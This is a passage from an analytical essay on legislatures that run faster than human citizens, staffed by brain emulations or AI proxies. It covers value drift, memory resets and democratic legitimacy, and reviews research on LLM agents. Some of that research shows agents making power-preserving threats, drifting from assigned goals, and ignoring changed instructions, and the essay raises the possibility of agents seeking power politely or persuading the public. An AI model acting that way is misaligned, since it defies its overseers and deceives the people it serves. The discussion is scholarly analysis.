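- **The constitution** was either a minimal charter with weakly enforced rules or a fuller one, which told legislators and the executive to include minorities, admit trade-offs and put public welfare first.
- **Debate** was either free or guided by the mediator, which summarised the arguments and proposed compromises.

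A program measured self-serving conduct by searching the agents' speeches, bills and media reports for eight types of language, such as proposals to ban the opposition from a debate or suspend civil liberties. It weighted each instance by severity and added the weights to get a Power-Preservation Index, where lower is better. Srinivasan and Patapati report results for three of the eight possible combinations, all with first-past-the-post elections.

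| Measure (average) | Minimal charter, free debate | Fuller charter, free debate | Fuller charter, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Preservation Index | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Policy stability | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Change in citizen welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Polarization | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The fuller charter halved the index, and adding the mediator halved it again. During the budget crisis, one legislator under the weakest rules threatened the others: "Pass this bill, or I'll gut your districts' projects one by one". Under the strongest rules, the mediator combined a temporary wealth tax for the progressives, independent audits for the conservatives, and an expiry date for the libertarians.

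This is encouraging for anyone designing a fast body, because changing the rules was enough to improve the behaviour of quite unpleasant characters. The differences between the averages are also large compared with the variation between runs. But the researchers made only a few runs of each combination, and the results can't show whether proportional representation would have helped or what the mediator would have achieved under the minimal charter.

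A larger problem is that the simulated charter was text the researchers added to the agents' instructions. A human constitution restrains politicians who would like to break it, because courts can strike down their laws and officials can refuse illegal orders. A model told to protect minorities will probably write fewer sentences about banning the opposition, which are what the index counts. Part of the improvement may therefore show only that language models follow instructions. An agent that had learned to pursue power politely could have scored well, and Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge that the index may miss subtle manipulation.

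A harder test would give some legislators a strong reason to break the charter, leave enforcement to other agents, and measure who got the money and water rather than what the agents said. It would also check whether the mediator's compromises came from persuasion. There is reason to doubt that they did, because agents in the Korean experiments by Jang's team changed sides about as much when they could not hear their opponents.

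Even a convincing simulation of this kind could not show whether real people would accept nine policies from a chamber they had not elected, or want that many. The ten citizens were language models playing characters, and their welfare was a number the simulation produced.

The simulated society was also very young. A charter that still restrained its members in the tenth session might no longer do so by the thousandth. If each session lasted one subjective year, a chamber running at a thousand times human speed would reach its thousandth session within a calendar year.

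## Would the members drift away from the people they stand for?

A charter might stop constraining the members by the thousandth session simply because they had changed. Suppose voters elect a nurse, and an emulation of her sits in a chamber that runs at a thousand times human speed. After a few months she has spent centuries in the company of legislators, and she may no longer think like the woman the voters chose. Separately, she may have lost touch with her constituents, because they change too. If her district turned against nuclear power last winter, she now disagrees with it if she has kept her old view. She and her colleagues may also have come to think alike, so that the chamber no longer reflects the disagreements of a divided country.

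Some change would be welcome. A member who studies pensions for a subjective decade ought to know more at the end, and her constituents might agree with her new view if they had heard what she heard. But learning and drift look the same from outside, because in both cases she promised to keep the pension age at 67 and now votes for 69.

### How far views could wander

A simple model gives a feel for the size of the problem. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how an emulation's views change. Let one unit be the distance that a person's views typically move in a year. If views wander at random, some of the moves cancel out, and the distance from the starting point grows with the square root of subjective time. If views keep moving in one direction, nothing cancels, and the distance grows in proportion to subjective time. After *t* calendar years at speed-up factor *s*,

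random drift = √(*s* × *t*)

steady drift = *s* × *t*

| Drift, in units | *s* = 1 (human) | *s* = 30 | *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one calendar year | 1 | 5.5 | 32 |
| Steady, one calendar year | 1 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Random, four-year term | 2 | 11 | 63 |
| Steady, four-year term | 4 | 120 | 4,000 |

Random changes in the constituents' own views add little to the gap. One unit of such change raises the gap for a member running a thousand times faster from 31.62 to 31.64 after a year. The figures for steady drift can't be literally true, because a member can't move past the end of the political spectrum. She would reach whatever limit there is and stay there.

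*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, lists the usual causes of change in human values as ageing, social pressure, new information or arguments, and physical conditions such as hunger. An emulation would never go hungry, but she would hear arguments and feel her colleagues' disapproval all day. Ageing and social pressure tend to push people in a consistent direction, so at least part of the drift would probably be steady.

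Human representatives drift too, but voters keep pulling them back. Suppose that letters, meetings and campaigns halve the gap between a representative and the voters once every calendar year. If a human politician drifts steadily by one unit a year, the gap eventually swings between 1 and 2. For a member who runs a thousand times faster and drifts at the same rate per subjective year, it swings between 1,000 and 2,000. If the drift is random, the gap swings between about 18 and 37 for the fast member and between 0.6 and 1.2 for the human. Because the fast member lives through a thousand subjective years in each calendar year, voters close only about 0.07 percent of the gap per subjective year.

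A chamber's size partly protects it against random drift. If 100 members drift independently, their movements partly cancel out, and their average position moves only a tenth as far as a typical member does, or 3.2 units in a calendar year instead of 32. For this reason, *AGI and Lock-in* recommends majority votes among many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds as a remedy for random drift. As with the errors of AI proxies, though, this works only if the members judge independently, which is less likely among legislators because they talk to each other.

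### AI agents on long runs

Researchers have begun to measure drift in AI agents. For their *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave language models a goal and tested whether they kept to it over more than 100,000 tokens of text. All the agents drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and when messages pressed them towards a competing goal. This seemed to be partly because the models increasingly imitated patterns in the text as it grew longer.

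Newer models drift much less from their goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation from the earlier work in which an agent runs a fund and must maximise profits while messages urge it to cut emissions. Over 30 steps, every model tested except the old GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal almost perfectly.

Some of them were worse at following a change of instructions. When the researchers changed the goal from profits to emissions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did a version of Claude that reasons step by step. A representative who behaved like the two models that didn't switch would go on acting on wishes her voters had given up.

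In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 AI characters the backgrounds and values of real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. The characters discussed topics such as the retirement age in pairs, and each kept a summary of its earlier conversations. Only 2 to 7 percent drifted substantially over repeated discussions, but more than half failed to express their assigned values from the outset, so a chamber of such characters would misrepresent the public even before any drift. Moderate characters also tended to slide towards traditional values and a concern with security, while some rare combinations of values became too common.

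A model's character can also shift. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) measured, inside three open models, how close each stayed to its usual character as a helpful assistant. All three moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical conversations about AI. A chamber debating rights for digital minds would have many philosophical conversations like these. But a proxy is supposed to leave its default character to speak for someone else, so this measure can't show whether it still speaks for the right person.

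Models that debate each other also grow more alike, though unevenly. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates between pairs of different models and between each model and a copy of itself. On average, two models' final statements were 23.6 percent closer to each other when they had debated each other than when each had debated its copy. One pair ended 68 percent closer and another slightly further apart.

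Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way towards its partners' usual way of speaking, and GPT-4.1 nano about two thirds. In a chamber, this unequal influence would stop random errors from cancelling out, because the members would move towards the most influential model. Several models also softened their positions, but Grok 4.1 kept its own even as its language grew closer to its opponents'.

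In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at the company Emergence AI tried longer runs, letting societies of ten agents govern themselves for 15 days. When all ten ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 percent of the votes were in favour. In a society that mixed models from four companies, support was around 55 percent, and some agents behaved differently than the same models had in single-model societies. Ten copies of one model probably agreed about most things from the start, so the first society's near-unanimity may not be a result of convergence.

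Most of these tests are short by the standards of a fast-running legislature. The first test's 100,000 tokens are about 75,000 words, roughly what the imaginary chamber running at a thousand times human speed would say in one subjective day. That day would last less than a minute and a half of ordinary time. The results bear directly on AI proxies, although companies have since released stronger models. They are a poor guide to emulations, which would change for human reasons.

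### Crews that grew apart from mission control

For emulations, the closest human comparison is a small crew cut off from the people who give it instructions. In the Mars-500 experiment, six men lived in a mock spacecraft in Moscow for 520 days, with delayed communications for most of that time, and reported their conflicts every week. Basner, Dinges and colleagues counted 41 conflicts with mission control and only 8 within the crew in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (2014). Space psychologists speak of "detachment". According to *Living on the edge*, crews direct their accumulated bad feelings at mission control and may eventually join in resisting its advice and decisions.

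The Mars-500 figures don't show the crew and mission control steadily growing apart, though. Two of the six men reported 85 percent of the conflicts, and the crew's conflicts with mission control fell from 23 in the first half of the mission to 12 in the second.

A drop in conflicts may only mean that the two sides are in less contact. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) reports on three women and three men on a simulated 120-day Moon mission. The crew held 320 calls with mission control in the first ten days and 34 in the last ten. Between those periods, a five-minute delay ruled out calls. The number of video messages the crew sent each week then fell from 200 to under 120, and crew members mentioned problems and requests less often. Their ways of communicating also became more alike.

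Supolkina and colleagues think this was partly a sign of success, because a crew that has learned its job needs less help. A legislator may also stop needing her constituents' advice on how to run a committee, but she still has to find out what they want.

Values can change in isolation too. *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* (Sandal and Smith, 2026) questioned twelve men before, during and after stays of about six months. Pleasure and power (status and control over others) became more important to them early in the mission and less important later. Concern for the people around them fell, then recovered towards the end and after their return. The astronauts' values moved and then came back, which fits neither random nor steady drift. The prospect of going home may have helped reverse the changes, and a fast member with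 2,000 subjective years left to serve would have no such prospect.

A group's average can also hide an exception. *Effects of isolation, crowding, and different psychological countermeasures on crew behavior* describes an isolated crew in which five members' goals grew closer while one member's moved away. In a legislature, the member who moved away from the group might be the only one whose goals still matched her voters'.

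Emulations would have human minds, so evidence from these crews is more relevant to them than evidence from any AI agent, but it is thin. The crews were tiny and carefully selected, they were away for months instead of centuries, and mission control was more like an employer than an electorate. Their isolation was also very mild, since a reply could arrive in about ten minutes on the simulated Moon mission.

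### Starting again from a saved state

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described the most direct way to prevent drift. Each emulation works for a short time, and then a fresh copy of the same saved state replaces it. Testers could examine that state as thoroughly as they liked, and every copy would start with the loyalties they had found. Shulman was writing about soldiers, police and bureaucrats, not legislators. He noted that the method could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or make a totalitarian state permanent.

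In the illustrative model, resets keep members much closer to their voters. Suppose the chamber resets its members to their election-day state once every subjective month, which is every 44 minutes at a thousand times human speed. Members then drift at random by no more than about 0.3 units between resets. The voters move 2 units over a four-year term, so the gap at the end is about 2 units instead of 63. A human politician whose views wandered separately from the voters' would do slightly worse, with a gap of 2.8 units.

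The drawback of monthly resets is that no member remembers anything from more than a month ago. A budget that took a subjective year to negotiate would pass through twelve sets of members. They could read the record, but a month of debate comes to about 2.2 million words, which takes 19 days to read at 240 words a minute for eight hours a day. After two months, no member could finish the record before her own reset. A lobbyist who found an argument that worked on one copy could use it on all the later ones, and a member who saw through the argument would forget this at her next reset.

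A member reset to the saved state also knows nothing of what constituents have thought since election day. This matters little in the first few weeks but more with every year, and it would matter most if nobody ever replaced the saved state. Finnveden and colleagues argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution with such tools could keep its values fixed for millions of years, and they note that resets also block changes people would want, such as those that come from reflection. Members saved in 1950 and reset ever since would still hold 1950 opinions about divorce and homosexuality, however often someone persuaded them otherwise. Regular elections would prevent this if each winner supplied a new scan. Even then, whoever ran the machines could use a reset to undo a conclusion they disliked.

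Hanson doubted that resets were worthwhile. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), he argued that relying on brief copies could greatly reduce innovation, because there may be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different tasks. In a legislature, one copy of a member might become an expert on pensions and another on defence, and a reset would erase both kinds of expertise.

He also questioned whether a mind's values are separate enough from the rest of it to stay fixed while the rest learns. He pointed out that people with different values already cooperate through contracts, property and trade. This second objection is stronger for a parliament, which exists because citizens disagree.

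Yet if minds grow inflexible within a few subjective centuries, as Hanson expects, members of a chamber this fast can't serve a whole term. An inflexible member might stop drifting, but by her three-hundredth subjective year she would already be 17 units from where she began. The chamber would have to replace its members mid-term, and could choose only how often and with what.

### Resetting without forgetting everything

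Staggering the resets is the simplest improvement. If members served for one subjective year and the chamber reset eight or nine of its 100 members each subjective month, most members would always remember the current debates. The United States Senate maintains continuity similarly, by putting a third of its seats up for election every two years. But newly reset members would learn from colleagues who had served longer, and might pick up their drift along with their knowledge.

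A written handover carries the same risk, and there is some evidence for it. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini run the simulated fund until it had drifted, then gave its record to newer models and had them take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal when working alone, continued the drift. Models that reason step by step resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Some of the others recognised the right goal but failed to pursue it.

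These successors read the full record, so a short note written for a successor might do less harm. The effect also differed greatly between this simulation and a second one set in an emergency room. Nobody knows how an emulation would react, but she might be especially likely to trust notes from an earlier copy of herself.

Another option is for the politician to stay in her district while the chamber takes a new copy of her every year. This would require a scan that left her alive, which the first scans probably won't. It also helps only if her views change as her neighbours' do. If they drift independently, a new copy at the end of a four-year term is 2.8 units from the voters, while the election-day copy is 2 units away. An AI proxy is much easier to update, because it can interview its owner again. But its owner may not bother, since hardly anyone on Habermolt ever corrected a proxy's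 opinion.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a chamber could keep its experienced members by checking them against fresh copies. For the nurse who now wants a pension age of 69, the chamber would start several copies of her from election day and give each a faithful summary of her later self's reasons, with the arguments in a different order for each copy. If the copies firmly reject the change, or if their answers depend on the order, she may have drifted.

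This preserves what members have learned, and the copies need to run only briefly. But a fresh copy might reject a sound conclusion that took ten years of study to understand. If the chamber always sided with the fresh copies, its members would eventually learn to avoid any subject that tended to change their minds.

### What the members are owed

An emulation may well be a person, so resets raise an ethical problem as well as an engineering one. Monthly resets would end 12,000 copies per seat in a calendar year, or 1.2 million in a chamber of 100.

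Shulman thought that some people would consent to this. They might share the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that psychological connections matter more than personal identity, and so think that being replaced by last night's copy was no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. Others might accept their own end for a cause, as a soldier might, as long as another copy took up their plans and commitments. Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a short-lived copy as something they choose not to remember, and points out that copies could agree to the terms before they are made.

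Shulman cites a survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. But that copy keeps all the person's memories, whereas a reset removes the latest ones. The comparison with a forgotten night is fair for a copy that has served a day, but one that had served ten subjective years would lose ten years of work and friendship. Longer service makes each ending a greater loss, though it reduces the number of endings per seat in a calendar year from 12,000 to 100.

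Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma, whose makers erase her memories, adjust her values and delete copies of her until she is safe and useful. They list ten ways in which this plausibly wrongs her. Three of them apply to resets:

- **Destruction:** the chamber would delete someone who had done nothing wrong.
- **Brainwashing:** it would remove her new beliefs because they differed from the approved ones.
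- **Stunting:** it would prevent her from ever outgrowing the opinions she held on election day.

Backups don't settle the matter for them, because someone would have to decide when to make one and ensure that nobody eventually destroyed it.

They are also sceptical of consent, partly because Emma's makers would have to produce it through a process she never agreed to. A politician is in a better position, since she could study the terms as an ordinary adult and refuse to be scanned. But Bradley and Saad add that consent doesn't guarantee consent later, after a mind has changed. A member might sign willingly and, ten subjective years later, no longer want to be reset. The chamber could let her refuse, but the resets are meant for the members who have changed most, and they might be the most likely to refuse.

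AI proxies may have no interests to harm. Bradley and Saad argue that even a small chance that a system has interests is enough to require a justification, while Finnveden and colleagues think it may be possible to design AI systems that are not harmed by resets.

For emulations, retirement would be kinder than deletion. A reset only requires the old copy to leave the chamber, and she could go on living elsewhere at human speed for about a thousandth of what she cost to run in office. If members served ten subjective years, each seat would add 100 retired copies per calendar year, which together would cost a tenth as much to run as the seat. If members served one month, each seat would add 12,000, which would cost twelve times as much as the seat. A country that wanted to treat its legislators decently would therefore have a financial reason to let them serve longer, even though each would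 drift by about 3 units over ten years instead of 0.3 over a month.

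## By which standards could such a body be judged legitimate?

Even members who never drifted would pass laws that some citizens hated. Human parliaments also pass such laws, and most of the people who oppose them obey anyway. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, attributes this to their beliefs about legitimacy. People who think a government is legitimate feel they ought to comply with a law even when it hurts them and they could easily break it. Without such beliefs, he argues, a government would either be ineffective or have to become a police state.

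How much legitimacy a body needs depends on what it decides. Few people would object to a fast council that set the size of electrical plugs, but many would if it set the pension age. Scharpf argues that policies that seriously affect life, liberty or property, or offend deeply held values, need a stronger justification than policies that leave everyone better off.

### Participation, results and procedure

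Scharpf distinguishes two kinds of democratic legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation and from a government that responds to what they want. Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve their common problems. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2013) adds throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process by which a government turns demands into decisions. She judges it by efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation.

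An institution can do well by one standard and badly by another. The European Central Bank has little input legitimacy, since voters don't elect its leaders and Scharpf finds it better insulated from politicians than any national central bank. Its main claim to legitimacy is that it keeps prices stable. Richard Nixon had plenty of input legitimacy, having won 49 of the 50 states in 1972, and Schmidt credits him with achievements such as new environmental policies and the opening to China. But a failure of procedure, the cover-up of the Watergate burglary, ruined him.

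### How the three designs score

Emulated legislators have some input legitimacy because voters elect them, but it also requires them to respond to voters, which they can hardly do when a voter's reply takes months or years of their own time. An assembly of AI proxies has more input legitimacy in theory than any parliament in history, since every adult has a seat. But the tests of digital twins showed that a proxy may express opinions its owner doesn't hold. AI officials can get input legitimacy only from the elected government that appoints them, as central bankers do.

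Efficacy depends mainly on whether a body's rules let it reach decisions. European governments often struggle to do so because some decisions need unanimity, which lets any one government block a deal. All three designs should do well, since fast negotiators could try hundreds of possible deals in a morning. But efficacy does the least to make a body democratic. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) leaves efficacy out of its analysis because it is mostly technical.

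Accountability can be broken down into three steps: an official provides information, others discuss it with her, and she may face a reward or a punishment. An emulated legislator could provide information immediately, but citizens thinking at ordinary human speed would be late to discuss it and to reward or punish her. With proxies, it is unclear whom to hold accountable. If 50 million proxies passed a disastrous law, their owners could say that they had never voted for it themselves, and the company that built the model could say that it had no seat in the legislature.

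An AI official has no career to lose, so any punishment must fall on the people who appointed or ran it. *Albania's AI minister*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, argues that appointing Diella, the AI minister, instead helps politicians avoid blame, because they can say that the algorithm decided if a losing company disputes a tender.

A fast body could be more transparent than any human parliament. Its members run on computers, so it could publish every word they said to each other, including the kind of private conversations in which human politicians do much of their bargaining. Schmidt regards transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because somebody also has to scrutinise what the body publishes. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for democratic decisions about AI that includes a stricter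 test, which is that a process should be "legible", so that people who took no part can understand it. A chamber that published 72 million words a day would be transparent but barely legible. Some philosophers go further and hold that laws need reasons citizens can understand.

Inclusiveness and openness concern whom a body consults while it works. Schmidt looks for a fair balance between interests, for example between businesses and unions. AI officials could have an advantage here because they could read every association's submission before a civil servant finished the first. But a small charity would still need weeks to write its submission, while a company that could afford fast lobbyists might answer each new draft within a minute. A chamber of emulations could therefore be open to everyone and still hear mostly from the rich. A proxy assembly would automatically include everyone, but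 only as the model simulated them.

Schmidt and Wood warn that these criteria can conflict and should not be used as a checklist. In a fast body, openness would conflict badly with efficacy, because each public consultation would take decades of the members' subjective time.

AI officials depend almost entirely on output for their legitimacy. Rama promised that Diella would make public tenders "100 per cent corruption-free", according to Dawn's *'Minister' generated by AI addresses Albania's legislature* (2025). Nearly everyone wants honest tenders, but most laws involve trade-offs between things people value differently. Schmidt accepts the argument that results confer legitimacy only if they also fit citizens' values.

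It is unclear whose values an AI official would apply. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a test of four language models on three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. In two of the dilemmas, Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice anyone, while the other three models readily did so. When the researchers told the models which moral theory to follow, Gemini mostly complied, but Llama's answers hardly changed. An official who divides a health budget faces choices of this kind, so patients might be treated differently depending on which company supplied the model.

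### Can good results make up for weak participation?

Some defenders of expert bodies think such bodies can be legitimate without voters' participation. Scharpf describes the case that Giandomenico Majone made for the European Union in the 1990s. Majone thought the Union mainly made rules that increased general welfare without seriously harming anyone, and that it had little power to tax or spend. He argued that voters didn't need to take part in making such rules, and that political interference would probably make them worse.

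A defender of a fast body could similarly argue that stopping a bank run or a war within an hour would serve even the citizens who were asleep, and that waiting to consult them would help nobody.

But most policies have losers. Scharpf points out that opening state monopolies to competition helped consumers, particularly of telephone services, but destroyed hundreds of thousands of jobs. Schmidt adds that experts don't produce good policy just by being independent. She cites European court rulings that limited unions' right to strike. One can see these as opening the market to all Europeans or as wrecking national systems of labour relations, and the judges' independence doesn't settle which view is right.

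Citizens accept independent bodies partly because politicians can overrule them. In most democracies, an ordinary law can change a central bank's decisions or end its independence. Schmidt describes such bodies as working in the "shadow of politics". The European Central Bank has more freedom because its mandate is in a treaty, which governments can change only unanimously.

A fast body would be hard to overrule even if doing so took only an ordinary law. In the two weeks a human parliament might take to rush through a repeal, members running a thousand times faster than humans would live through 38 years, and they could pass many other laws that depended on the one being repealed.

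Scharpf concludes that success by one standard can't fully make up for failure by another. An experiment by Engel and two colleagues suggests that such success might still make up for much of the failure. Participants earned money through a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30 percent of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. By default, chance decided which organisation got the money, but participants could pay for a say in the choice. The more influence they could have, the more they would pay for it and the more fully they paid their tax.

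This apparently strong support for participation came from participants who mostly expected, correctly, that the others would choose organisations they themselves found acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted a vote mainly to get the result they preferred. If so, people might give up some influence to a body that reliably delivered what they wanted. However, the participants were mostly students choosing among causes they largely liked, whereas a legislature often has to decide who loses.

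### Why good procedure doesn't compensate

If Schmidt is right, a fast body could not make up for weak participation with excellent procedure. More participation or better results usually improve people's opinion of a government, and each can partly offset a lack of the other. Good procedure tends to go unnoticed, but corruption, bias or incompetence can discredit even fair elections and successful policies. The European Commission under Jacques Santer did well in the negotiations that led to the euro and to the Union's enlargement, but scandals overshadowed this, including one about a commissioner who had given her dentist a large contract for HIV research.

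A rough formula, which is not Schmidt's, captures the idea:

legitimacy = throughput × (input + output)

Suppose a body's legitimacy score is the sum of its input and output, each rated from 0 to 10, multiplied by its throughput, the quality of its procedure, rated from 0 to 1. A body with an input of 2 and an output of 8 scores 10 if its throughput is 1 and 5 if its throughput is 0.5. A body with no input and no output scores zero however well it follows its rules. The formula is too generous in one way, because it lets output replace input completely, and Scharpf denies that output can do this.

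Schmidt's evidence consists of well-known cases, in which procedure and results are hard to separate. She argues that the misleading evidence about weapons of mass destruction hurt Tony Blair more than the decision to invade Iraq did. But the public might have been more forgiving if the invasion had turned out well.

If she is right, a fast chamber has a serious problem. Even if each of its 100 members abused their office only once in 200 subjective years, a chamber running a thousand times faster than humans would produce 500 scandals per calendar year.

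### Waiting for results

Judging such a body by its results also takes time, because, as Schmidt and Wood note, the effects of a policy are often unclear in the short term. It might take two years, including a downturn, to tell whether a new rule on bank lending had worked. The EU adopted 46 financial laws under the 2019–24 Commission. At ten times that rate, a body would adopt about 184 more laws in those two years, many of them affecting the same banks. Economists would struggle to tell which law had caused which effects.

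The body could estimate the effects itself, using simulations, but citizens would then have to trust the body to accept its estimates, and the results were supposed to give them a reason to trust it. Independent experts could check some of the estimates, though only at their own, slower speed.

Voters could judge the chamber by whether life had improved under it, rather than by its individual laws. Human governments face this test too, and it is often unreliable. Engel points out that the public may not notice either good or bad government. The problem would be worse for a body whose greatest successes lay in preventing disasters.

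Legitimacy that depends on results can also disappear quickly when the results are bad. Scharpf's *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) reports that trust in the European Union fell from 57 percent in September 2007 to 33 percent at the end of 2012, during the financial and euro crises. Voters who lose trust in an elected government can replace it at the next election without questioning the system, whereas a council of AI officials judged only by its results would have no other source of legitimacy when those results were bad.

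### What people think of AI decision-makers

Researchers have asked ordinary people to judge AI by all three standards. In April 2019 Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich gave 572 volunteers from a German survey panel a short text on how the European Union sets its budget. One group read that politicians decided alone, another that an AI system did, and a third that AI proposed a budget which politicians then passed. Everyone rated the process on scales from 1 to 5. Compared with politicians alone, the ratings were:

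| Standard | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Throughput | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |
| Output: reaching the stated goals | 0.22 lower | No clear difference |
| Output: approval of the decision | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |

The main conclusion of *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, is that people find AI more legitimate when it supports human decision-makers than when it replaces them. In the study in the last row, all three groups saw the same chart of how the money was divided, but people liked the budget less when they read that AI alone had set it. Starke and Lünich had expected the reverse. AI officials who relied on good results for their legitimacy would therefore start at a disadvantage, even if those results matched a human government's.

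The volunteers were better educated than the general public, and they answered before most people had used a chatbot. They also had a low opinion of the existing system, rating decision-making by politicians alone 1.90 out of 5 for input legitimacy.

A follow-up used a larger sample with quotas for age, gender and education. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version a citizens' council preselected the sites, and in the other an AI system did so, using data that included local attitudes. A regional authority made the final decision in both. The version with the citizens' council scored slightly higher on input, and the two versions showed no detectable difference on procedure or results.

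Half the respondents also read a quotation from a German minister describing energy as a weapon, but it did not make the AI version detectably more acceptable. This result matters because supporters of a fast body would probably appeal to emergencies. However, the survey took place in the summer of 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when many respondents already saw energy as a security issue.

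People are more hostile to AI that would replace legislators than to AI that would assist them. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) surveyed 990 people in the United Kingdom and 2,117 in Japan in November 2024. On a scale from 1 (no support) to 5 (complete support), AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions averaged 2.12 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan. AI or robots that make decisions for politicians averaged 1.40 and 2.21, and nearly four in five British respondents gave them the lowest score. British graduates supported AI assistance more than other respondents did, but supported AI taking over less.

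A system's design also affects how much people support it. Pickering and colleagues describe a British conjoint experiment from 2023, in which Horvath and colleagues asked people to judge imaginary AI public services whose features varied at random. High accuracy, transparency and an accessible way to appeal increased support, while the involvement of private companies reduced it. A fast body could probably offer accuracy more easily than a useful appeal, because the law might change many times before a citizen could file one.

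People's answers partly depend on what they want from democracy. König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, found that Germans were sceptical of AI in politics overall. Pickering and colleagues report that, in his study, people who valued liberal institutions or participation were more sceptical, while those who mainly wanted efficient results were more open to it. The public is thus divided over input and output, much as scholars are.

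Support is far higher in some polls. In a survey by the polling firm Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute, a free-market advocacy group, 41 percent of likely American voters aged 18 to 39 said they would back giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy decisions (Washington Times, 2025). Gudiño-Rosero cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 percent of participants approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest.

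In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) found an "AI penalty" in an experiment with a representative sample of 1,850 Germans. People were less willing to join a public deliberation, and expected less of it, if they learned that AI would help run it. A proxy assembly needs owners to instruct their proxies, so this penalty could weaken both its input and its public image.

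*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's personal experiences of an issue and displays them beside the predicted support for each policy. In an experiment, 181 people faced decisions that went against their preferences. Exploring the display made them see the decisions as more legitimate and increased their trust. This counts somewhat against Schmidt's view that people hardly notice good procedure. A fast body could publish such a display with every law, though the effect might weaken with repetition.

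None of these studies included a question about a legislature that runs faster than its citizens. Respondents who dislike the idea of an AI legislator might accept an emulation of a politician they had voted for, or they might find the emulation more disturbing than an AI.

### Acceptance and the right to rule

Even overwhelming support in surveys would not give a fast body the right to rule. The figures above depend heavily on the question. The American poll asked young voters to assume that AI continued to improve, while the British one asked adults of all ages about "AI or robots". A right to rule can't depend on how a question is worded. Answering a survey also doesn't commit people to anything, and they may not have thought about the subject before.

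A body could also create the public support it cites as evidence of its legitimacy. Engel notes that governments routinely manage how the public sees them and that AI could help by tailoring messages to each person. A chamber running a thousand times faster than humans could spend two subjective years preparing the next day's announcement. A later rise in its approval might show only that it had become good at persuasion.

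Low support doesn't settle whether a body is legitimate either. In 1959 two thirds of Swiss voters, all of them men, refused to let women vote in national elections. Few people would now say that a parliament elected by both sexes would have had less right to govern than one elected by men alone. Schmidt's own definition includes both whether citizens accept government and whether it is acceptable to them.

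Constitutional law offers a test that doesn't rely on opinion. As Engel explains, German law generally requires that any use of public power rest on a decision of the legislature, and that officials owe their posts to a chain of appointments leading back to parliament and so to the voters. An AI official appointed by a minister under a statute might satisfy the letter of this rule. Replacing parliament with an assembly of proxies would require a new constitution, because there would be no parliament for the chain to lead back to.

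Citizens could adopt a fast body by referendum. That would give it a much better claim to legitimacy than any survey could, because voters would have heard the arguments and would be bound by the result. But they would be consenting to the body as they understood it on polling day, and a year later its members would have had a thousand subjective years to change it into something different.

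## Must citizens be able to follow the reasons for a law?

Suppose voters do adopt a fast body by referendum, and it later raises the pension age to 69 after fifteen subjective years of debate. At a thousand times human speed, those years take five and a half days. A citizen who read the record for an hour a day would finish it in 75 years. She knows what the law requires, and that she voted for the body that made it. Several political philosophers make an argument which implies that this is not enough to bind her:

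1. Laws coerce people, because the state punishes those who break them.
2. Coercing people as equals requires reasons that they could examine.
3. People can't examine reasons that nobody outside the legislature can follow.

If all three premises are true, a legislature whose reasons no outsider can follow has no right to make laws, even good ones.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Lafont (2017) defends the second in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, arguing that citizens who impose laws on each other owe each other reasons that everyone can reasonably accept. Otherwise the losing side merely obeys the winners instead of taking part in governing itself. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) argues that scientists may ignore a long-disproved view to reach the truth faster, but a majority may not ignore a citizen it considers wrongheaded, because it is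 about to coerce him.

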